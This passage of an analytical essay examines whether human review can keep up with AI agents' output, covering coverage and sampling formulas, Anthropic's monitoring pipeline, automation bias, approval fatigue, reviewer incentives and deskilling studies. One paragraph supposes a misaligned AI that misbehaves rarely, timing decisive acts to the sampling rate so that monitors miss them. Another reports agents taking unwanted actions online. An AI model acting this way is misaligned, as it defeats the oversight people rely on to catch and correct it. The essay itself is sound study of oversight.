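Most of the economy is nowhere near this. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions between people and its agents, and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its public API. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes other industries as barely getting started. These are shares of one company's traffic and do not measure how much of an accountant's or a lawyer's work AI does. But an industry that hardly appears in that traffic has probably not handed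 most of its work to agents.

Ability also still limits how much work AI can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, according to the summary in its *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index.

The increase in software output has spread well beyond the AI companies. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's shared code, received about one billion commits (saved batches of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year by Anthropic's calculation. The number of people who can read code, and so could check these changes, has not grown at that rate.

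The first premise therefore holds for writing code at Anthropic and perhaps elsewhere in software. It holds for only part of the research at the two companies and not for the economy as a whole. The second premise is that human attention does not grow with output, and testing it means looking at how the share of output that people check changes as the volume grows.

### A formula for coverage

Suppose that *M* people do nothing but review, while *N* copies work at *s* times human speed. In an hour, the copies do what would take a person *N* · *s* hours. If checking a piece of work takes a fraction *v* of the time a person would need to do it, an hour's output takes *N* · *s* · *v* hours to check, and the reviewers have *M* hours. Coverage is therefore

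*c* = *M* / (*N* · *s* · *v*),

capped at 1, since nobody can examine more than everything.

With 1,000 reviewers, 30,000 copies and checking that takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the work, the reviewers can examine 33% of the output if the copies work at human speed. At ten times human speed, they can examine 3.3%. Full coverage at the higher speed would take 30,000 reviewers, one for each copy. For the original 1,000 to check everything, *v*, the ratio of checking time to doing time, would have to fall to 1/300, which allows 12 seconds to check what would have taken a person an hour.

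The formula overstates how much reviewers can check because it assumes they work as many hours as the copies. Copies can run all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. Correcting for this lowers the two results to about 8% and 0.8%. However, copies spend part of their time waiting for programs and experiments to finish, which lowers their effective speed. Much of their output also needs no review. For example, Anthropic mentions exploratory tools that employees would never have built without AI, and little is lost if one of these fails. If only a tenth of the output matters, and the 1,000 reviewers know which tenth, the share of it they can check is ten times as high.

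OpenAI's researchers have to supervise agents on top of their other work. At 3.1 agent-days per human day, with agents working at human speed and *v* at 0.1, checking everything would take each researcher about two and a half hours a day, which is heavy but possible. If the agents worked at ten times human speed, checking would take about 25 hours a day.

Much depends on *v*, which varies widely between kinds of work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Checking the fixes at *v* = 0.1 would take nearly five months, while checking the error rate takes minutes. The error rate is very good evidence that the fixes worked, but it cannot show whether any of them introduced a different fault elsewhere.

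Research can be harder to check than that. In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how to use a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. A person could read the score in seconds, but the score did not show that the method failed to transfer cleanly to full-size models. Someone had to run more experiments to find that out. When checking means repeating the work under new conditions, *v* can exceed 1.

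Better tools could reduce *v* as fast as the copies speed up. Automated tests already do this for simple bugs, and machine-checked proofs may do it for some harder ones. The formula treats *v* as a constant only because nobody has good measurements of how it is changing.

### What reaches a person at Anthropic

Anthropic's September report gives the clearest public example of how much agent activity gets checked at scale. The company had about 30,000 agents running at once, and they made over a billion decisions in a month. Its controls blocked about 21,000 of those decisions, or one in 47,000. Automated monitors also flagged around 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent read, wrote and did) a week. Further sorting reduced these to about 50 priority cases that reached people.

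Fifty cases out of 100,000 flagged transcripts is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The share of all transcripts must be far smaller, since most are never flagged.

That fraction leaves out most of the human attention at Anthropic, because the 50 cases don't include engineers reading their agents' results, asking for changes and approving code. The monitors look for agents doing something they should not, which is a narrower task than checking whether the agents' work is good. An engineer who asked for a faster database and got a slower one will usually notice without a monitor, but she is less likely to notice that the agent also tried to read a password file, because she was not looking for that.

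The figure is also partly a matter of choice. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take about 16,700 hours a week, the work of some 420 full-time readers. A company of Anthropic's size could hire them, but it would have to keep hiring. If the number of flags grew each quarter as fast as code per engineer apparently did between the second and third quarters, the company would need over 2,300 readers after one quarter and about 13,000 after two. Growth at that rate may not last, but human readers would fall behind even if growth were much slower, unless the flags became more accurate.

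The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that Anthropic carried out after its models had taken unwanted actions on the open internet. Anthropic used its own models to search in two stages and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 850 working years to read just those 9.2 million. The search worked, which shows the value of keeping records that can be checked later, but it took until August to find an incident from January.

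The value of the 50 cases depends on how reliably the AI monitors sorted them, which is a separate question. People can estimate what the monitors miss by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors passed. If they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contains a problem they would recognise. At ten minutes per transcript, this would take about a dozen people one week. The sample would be too small to reliably catch problems that occur once in a million transcripts, and with over a billion decisions a month, there could still be many of them.

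### When a sample is enough

Low coverage matters less when the same fault turns up many times. Suppose that *k* items contain similar faults, and that reviewers choose at random which items to open. They open a given faulty item with probability *c* and recognise the fault in it with probability *q*. Any one fault escapes them with probability 1 − *cq*. The chance that they catch at least one of the *k* is

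1 − (1 − *cq*)^*k*.

The table gives this chance for reviewers who recognise half of the faults they see.

| Coverage | 1 fault | 10 similar faults | 100 similar faults | 1,000 similar faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3.3% | 1.7% | 15% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 0.33% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 15% | 81% |

If reviewers check 3.3% of the output, they will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once, but they will probably notice one that occurs a hundred times. Checking a tenth as much output reduces their chance of noticing a fault about as much as if the fault occurred a tenth as often.

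AI copies are easier to oversee than people in one respect. Copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas engineers have different bad habits, so a copy's mistake is more likely to appear in a sample. Once the company has found it, one change to the model or its instructions can correct every copy, while correcting one engineer doesn't correct the others. A sample of 3.3% may therefore be real oversight for a common fault in database code, even though nobody reads the rest.

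The drawback for the company is delay. With *cq* at 0.0165, about 60 faults occur on average before reviewers catch the first. That many slow-loading web pages would be a nuisance, but that many security holes would be serious. Someone must then find and repair the earlier cases. Searching for a known fault is much easier than discovering a new one, but the fault may already have done irreversible damage.

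The formula also assumes that each faulty item gives the reviewers a fresh chance to recognise the fault. This assumption can fail badly for copies, because their shared weights will reproduce the same mistake in every copy. The repetition makes a familiar mistake easy to find, but it doesn't help reviewers find one they can't recognise. Suppose reviewers always recognise half of all types of fault and never recognise the other half. The average catch rate is still 50%, but for a hundred similar faults at 3.3% coverage, the chance of catching at least one drops from 81% to 48%. For the types that reviewers can't recognise, the chance is zero however many items they open.

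Sampling is very unlikely to catch a single decisive fault. If a bad decision to release a dangerous model happens once, a 3.3% sample with a 50% catch rate has less than a 2% chance of stopping it. Organisations therefore send every decision of certain kinds to a person, which raises the chance of stopping a bad one to the full 50%. OpenAI's rule that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy is an example. This works for decisions that everyone can identify in advance as important, but not for a decisive fault in work that looked routine, such as one wrong line in a program that selects training data.

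Rare faults are more worrying if an AI is misaligned, because a system trying to avoid detection has a reason to misbehave rarely. With a rough estimate of how its work was sampled, it could misbehave only when a single act would achieve a lot, which would place it in the first column of the table. Sampling therefore gives much weaker protection against this strategy than against accidental defects, whose frequency doesn't depend on how the work is checked. This is true whether or not current models plan this way.

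### The case of scientific papers

Scientific output has already grown faster than the number of people who could review it. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) found that the two main databases of scientific articles indexed about 47% more articles in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of working scientists had grown little if at all. Most of this growth came before AI could write a usable paragraph. Publishers earned more by publishing more, and universities rewarded scientists for long lists of papers.

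AI has since made papers easier to write. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After scientists began using AI for their writing, they posted about a third more papers on one large server and over 50% more on two others. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the ambition of early adopters. The data end in 2024, well before agents could run experiments and draft the results, so the effect is probably larger now.

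The study also found that more complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. An editor who used to set aside badly written papers after a page now has to read further to tell a weak paper from a strong one, which raises *v* at the same time as the volume.

Peer review has been roughly balanced because the people who write papers also review them. If each paper needs three reviews, a scientist who publishes three papers a year has to write nine reviews to do her share. If AI helps her publish four, her share rises to twelve, but she has no more time for reviewing unless AI helps with that too. AI copies in a company upset this balance completely, because they add output without adding any human reviewers.

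When submissions increase, journals rarely leave papers unreviewed, because an editor who has promised peer review finds somebody to do it. Instead, reviewers spend less time on each paper or know less about its subject. If the number of papers per reviewer grows by a third, a reviewer who had six hours for each paper now has four and a half. Software teams can do the same by opening every change and reading none of them closely. This is often worse than reading a small sample carefully, because careful readers of 3% of the changes will eventually find a subtle fault that keeps recurring, while people who skim all of them may miss it every time.

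## Why people approve work they have not properly checked

A person who opens a faulty item may still approve it. Part of the argument's third premise is that this becomes more common as AI takes over the work, so the catch rate falls along with coverage. Psychologists have long studied why people miss faults, mostly in jobs such as baggage screening and radiology. More recently, researchers have tested people who check the work of AI agents.

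### Trusting a check that passed

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Each participant used the agent for six short programming tasks, and in two of them its code was correct. In another two, the code contained a fault that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but violated a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

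Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Only some of these misses are automation bias in the strict sense. Some participants produced evidence of the fault and misread it, but others had no evidence against the code because their generic tests could not have exposed the fault. The experiment also had no comparison group checking a human colleague's code, which participants might have trusted just as much. Still, most of the people who missed a fault believed they had delivered a correct program, so they had no reason to look again or ask for help.

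*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which is a problem if the AI can be confidently wrong. They did this even though they gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information.

### How quickly attention fades

Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, declines the longer nothing happens. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of a very fast decline. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

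Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in manual mode it asks the user for permission before it acts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use it in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

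Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic filter as the default for most users, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also did not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even with these limitations, 17% is still not a good result for people who had only just begun.

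### Missing faults because they are rare

The *low-prevalence effect* is people's tendency to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. A screener who has not seen a weapon for months is more likely to miss the next one than a screener who searches hard because every second bag contains one. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that well under 1% of real cancer scans and airport bags contain a target.

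Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search displays of twelve letters for a T among Ls. In one block of 250 displays, 10% contained a T. Another block had the same share of Ts plus 50 extra displays, and the students learned the right answer after each extra one. For half of the students, all the extra displays contained a T, which raised the overall share to 25%. For the other students, 50% of the extra displays did. Both groups found significantly more of the original Ts in the block with extra displays, although those Ts were no easier to see. They also took longer to decide that a display had no T, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. A further experiment indicated that the improvement came from Ts seeming more common, not from learning the right answers.

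The effect may be weaker for reviewing a program than for finding a letter, because a review takes minutes or hours rather than seconds and tests can help. If the effect does carry over, the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues measured probably makes reviewers look better than they would be in practice. Two-thirds of the tasks in that study contained a fault, a far higher share than a reviewer would expect from a good agent.

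Fewer faults can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an agent improves so that 1% of its work is faulty instead of 10%, and its reviewers become so inattentive that they catch 40% of the faults instead of 80%. In a thousand items, they would then miss 6 faults instead of 20. The overall result would be worse only if those 6 faults together did more harm than the 20 did.

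### When every action needs permission

Repeated requests for approval can also cause approval fatigue, where people stop reading the requests and click to get on with their work. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are for harmless commands, so this rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, but the 13.6% result suggests that many of the approvals are automatic. Users are far more critical when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, and they reject 39% of plans.

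Many users also turn off some or all of the permission requests. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

Asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and finds that safety is greatest when the agent sends only some of its actions for approval. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and a simple filter can pick out 50 suspicious actions that include 8 of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions when requests are few and 5% when they are many, she stops an average of 1.4 when she reviews only those 50 and 0.5 when she reviews all 1,000, so most of the dangerous actions get through either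 way.

### What it costs to keep someone attentive

Careless approval can be a sensible response to how an employer pays, so fatigue and habit may not fully explain it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which paying someone to check an AI's work properly becomes more expensive as the AI fails less often. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

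Suppose a careful check reveals any fault but takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. Her employer can't see whether she checks, but learns later whether each item was correct and pays her a bonus if it was. When 10% of the AI's work is faulty, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile. When 1% is faulty, it has to be at least $100. Because the employer also pays the bonus for the 99 items in 100 that were correct anyway, finding one fault then costs $10,000 in bonuses.

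| Faulty share of the AI's work | Cost of effort per fault found | Bonus needed for each correct item | Bonuses paid per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second column is what the employer would pay if she could watch the reviewer work. It rises because someone has to read more items to find each fault. The last column rises much faster because the employer is trying to buy effort she can't see.

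No firm would pay a million dollars to find an ordinary bug. According to a summary of the Wharton research in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a rational firm may delay adopting the better AI, rely on it without review and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. If a firm instead adopts the better AI without delay and has people review its work for ordinary pay, the oversight is nominal.

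The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The reviewer in the model cares only about money and effort, and her pay can't fall below zero, so the employer can't fine her for missing a fault. The model leaves out other reasons to check, such as a surgeon's or bridge engineer's fear of losing a licence. Better pay schemes may also help. Yin and colleagues proved that no scheme based only on whether the results are correct can avoid the problem, but the minimum they derived for pay schemes in general rises much more slowly as faults become rarer. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it triples as the faulty share falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the bonus in the table rises a hundredfold.

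Yin and colleagues also proposed planting faults and paying reviewers to find them. If the employer plants faults in 5% of the items and pays $20 for each one found, the reviewer earns an average of $1 per check, however good the AI is. The scheme works only if she cannot recognise a planted item without checking it, and it has been tested only in theory and simulation. Even if it works, when one item in a thousand has a real fault, finding that fault costs roughly $1,000 in effort, so the scheme is worthwhile only for work in which a fault does at least that much damage.

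### How developers oversee agents

Developers who use agents every day have found their own ways to save effort. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. They put much of their effort in beforehand, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete, or by agreeing on a plan and dividing the task into small pieces. They also reviewed the finished code, but often took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the summary and the function names, and several trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One developer read every line of a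 feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided that the lines "looked legit", and released it. They had read all the code but would probably have missed almost any fault peculiar to Go.

One developer took no shortcuts and approved every line separately, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. Several others were strict about code for existing products but relaxed about prototypes.

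Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since agents produce more than anyone can read. That describes the developers' position fairly, but it doesn't make the shortcuts reliable. Relying on tests fails when wrong code passes the check, which is how most participants in the Python experiment went wrong. Checking plans early is more promising, because rejecting a bad plan prevents a whole set of faults. Users' readiness to reject plans suggests that they do read them, but how often they reject the right ones is unknown. The interviews also predate much of the growth in what agents can do, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks.

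### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next), compared with about 5% for new users.

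Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users switch from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This could well be better oversight. Someone who ignores fifty trivial requests and pays attention to the overall direction may notice more than someone who clicks to approve each one, and the results with planted commands show how little that clicking achieves.

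The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer attention than it appears. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but those who have switched off the requests can stop it only by interrupting. Switching them off would therefore lead to some increase in interruptions even if people paid no more attention than before. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

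In data from other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests, plausibly, that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Agents can partly compensate by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Such requests don't help when the agent is confident but wrong.

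A test with planted errors could settle whether experienced users who let agents run without approval catch more errors than new users who approve each step.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems reinforce one another and that "oversight degrades the overseer". People tire after hours of approving an agent's actions, and over months of leaving the work to agents they lose some of the skill needed to judge it. The argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

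Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its explanation reads well. The agent's developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training. Later versions then produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which give the next reviewer less reason to stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and cite evidence for parts of it, such as users' preference for flattering models, but they have no experiment that follows a working agent through the whole loop.

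They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues partly supports both views. Frequent users of agents did no better than others at finding silent faults, so exposure alone doesn't seem to teach people much. But between the two halves of the experiment, participants saw how their first programs had actually performed, and their success with silent faults rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the gain. Their confidence in their programs hardly changed.

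Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and want organisations to combine several. Most are meant to make people think before they approve, reduce how much they are asked to approve, or detect when they have stopped paying attention.

An interface could make reviewers think by having them write down their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what would change their mind. Simpler measures have a discouraging record in visual search. Making people wait before they answered did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), signing a pledge reduced the effect when participants searched for letters but not when they searched for cancers in mammograms. Falsely telling participants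 that they had missed cancers did reduce misses, but it also increased false alarms. Warnings about AI errors look somewhat more promising. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received such a warning reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. However, noticing that an AI makes errors is easier than finding a particular one.

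The case for asking people to approve less is stronger. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent may act freely and letting people review a finished unit of work all at once. The fatigue model and the results of Agarwal and colleagues both support asking for fewer approvals. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found leaves cases to the AI when it is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing. The weakness of such a policy is that nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

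Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people spend on each review to detect lapses in attention. In the Python experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, so very short reviews may be a useful warning sign. However, part of that difference must be the time spent repairing the fault. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers could learn to satisfy the measure. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment makes breaks an obvious thing to try, but that experiment did not test them.

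Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to plant known errors in an agent's output and to give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Airports in many countries already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The experiments with letters suggest that planted errors can raise the catch rate as well as measure it, but only for faults that resemble them. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts much more than it helped them find Os. Eye tracking showed that they did this by looking first at letters that shared features with the one they had been seeing most, rather than by inspecting more letters. A company that plants familiar bugs could therefore make its reviewers very good at finding familiar bugs without improving their ability to find other faults.

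## How people lose their grasp of AI-produced work

A reviewer who is rested, well paid and has plenty of time may still approve a faulty program because she doesn't understand it. The third premise implies that more reviewers will lack this understanding as AI takes over the work. People who stop doing the work may lose their skills, and newcomers may never acquire them. The work may also become so large or unfamiliar that even a skilled person can't follow it.

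### Bainbridge's plant operators

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators lose skill in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person stands by for emergencies. An experienced operator who wants to change the plant's output makes a few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

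People also lose knowledge they don't use. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how an industrial plant behaves only by using what they know and seeing what happens, and that without practice they would remember little from a classroom course. She reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Unlike this operator, an engineer who reviews an agent's code rarely has to take over within seconds and can look things up. She is more like a monitor, who only has to notice that the computer is going wrong and call for help. Bainbridge thought monitoring raised a more serious problem, and called it "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. He can't check each decision as it happens, so he can only judge whether the decisions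 seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear what standard he should use.

Her main remedy for fading skills was practice, either at the real controls for part of each shift or on a simulator. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she also wanted operators to learn general strategies. She added that the most reliable plants might need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice. Barry Strauch reviewed her influence much later in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

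### Experts who work alongside AI

The best-known recent evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

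The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised experiment. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed that winter. An independent expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) gave the same warning. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill after working with AI.

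The change happened within three months, and doctors with 28 years of experience are unlikely to lose their skill that quickly. They may instead have begun to search less actively because the software did some of the searching on other days. If so, their performance should recover once they stop using the AI altogether.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI improves or erodes doctors' skills. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors used AI, while they used it and after they stopped.

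| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | AI off, but on for other patients | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The Polish row shows the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, and the Norwegian rows show the share in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages can be compared within a row but not between countries. Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69. A lasting loss as large as the Polish drop therefore looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

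The Norwegian test was weak in two respects. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have ignored it, which would have given them little chance to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden any loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary, lasting only as long as doctors use AI for some of their patients. If so, it could fade at a hospital whose software fails for a month. This is less reassuring for human review of AI copies' work, because the reviewers will be working with AI every day.

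### People who learn with AI help

There is better evidence about newcomers, because researchers have run randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and explaining the ideas behind Trio. People need these skills to check AI-written code.

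According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin say the group without AI scored higher because its members ran into errors and solved them on their own.

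More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, but they were new to Trio. Experienced engineers are in the same position whenever an agent uses a library or language they have never worked with. One example is the developer who released a feature in Go because the lines looked right.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 24% to 39% in three of them and from 65% to 86% in the other three. The programmers who scored 86% had the AI write the code and then worked to understand it. They took about 24 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who just handed the tasks to the AI. The six groups averaged only about four people each, and people who like to understand code may learn more under any conditions. Still, the result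 suggests that AI can both produce work and explain it, and that a few extra minutes may be enough to keep most of the learning. It is unclear whether employers who count finished tasks will allow that extra time.

Other studies mostly agree, but their designs are weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for AI did worse in the last phase, though people who found the puzzles hard may have asked for it more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. One style of practice was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on elite contest rosters. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for these contests takes real skill, so people who use AI to avoid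 practising are filtered out, leaving those who use it to add to their practice. An employer could apply the same filter by testing reviewers without AI.

Colonoscopy also provides a counterexample. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later examinations than those who had learned without it, but it covered only six doctors. Nobody has yet followed a large group of learners for years. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the datasets with millions of observations don't record what people learned, and the experiments that do record it have about a thousand participants at most.

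A profession whose newcomers stop learning loses its skill slowly. If careers last 40 years and people retire at a steady rate, newcomers make up 7.5% of the workforce after three years and half of it after twenty. In his 2021 story, Christiano imagined the whole transition taking roughly three years. If AI develops that fast, most reviewers will have learned their trade before it began, and the lack of trained newcomers will hardly affect the share of errors caught. Bainbridge's worry about later generations applies to a slower transition, which would otherwise give people time to adapt.

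### Whether the lost skills matter

Some people who work closely with AI doubt that these skills will be needed. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Many preferred to hand over tasks whose results they could easily check.

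Several respondents worried about what they no longer learned. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of documentation and code unrelated to the bug, and so builds up a picture of the whole system. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer never forms that picture. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior colleague might have that only someone experienced would recognise as a mistake. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the skills that using it may erode. One respondent worried much more about losing the ability to supervise AI safely than about losing the ability to do the work alone.

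Others were relaxed about losing skills. One admitted that their software engineering skills had declined but thought they would come back if needed. Another expected that coding would never return to what it was, so rusty skills wouldn't matter. Some compared the change to earlier ones, when programmers stopped writing processor instructions and managing memory by hand. A few occasionally practised without Claude to stay sharp. The respondents were partly self-selected and not anonymous, and an engineer who can no longer recognise some type of fault may not know it. Their opinions are therefore better evidence of what people worry about than of what they have lost.

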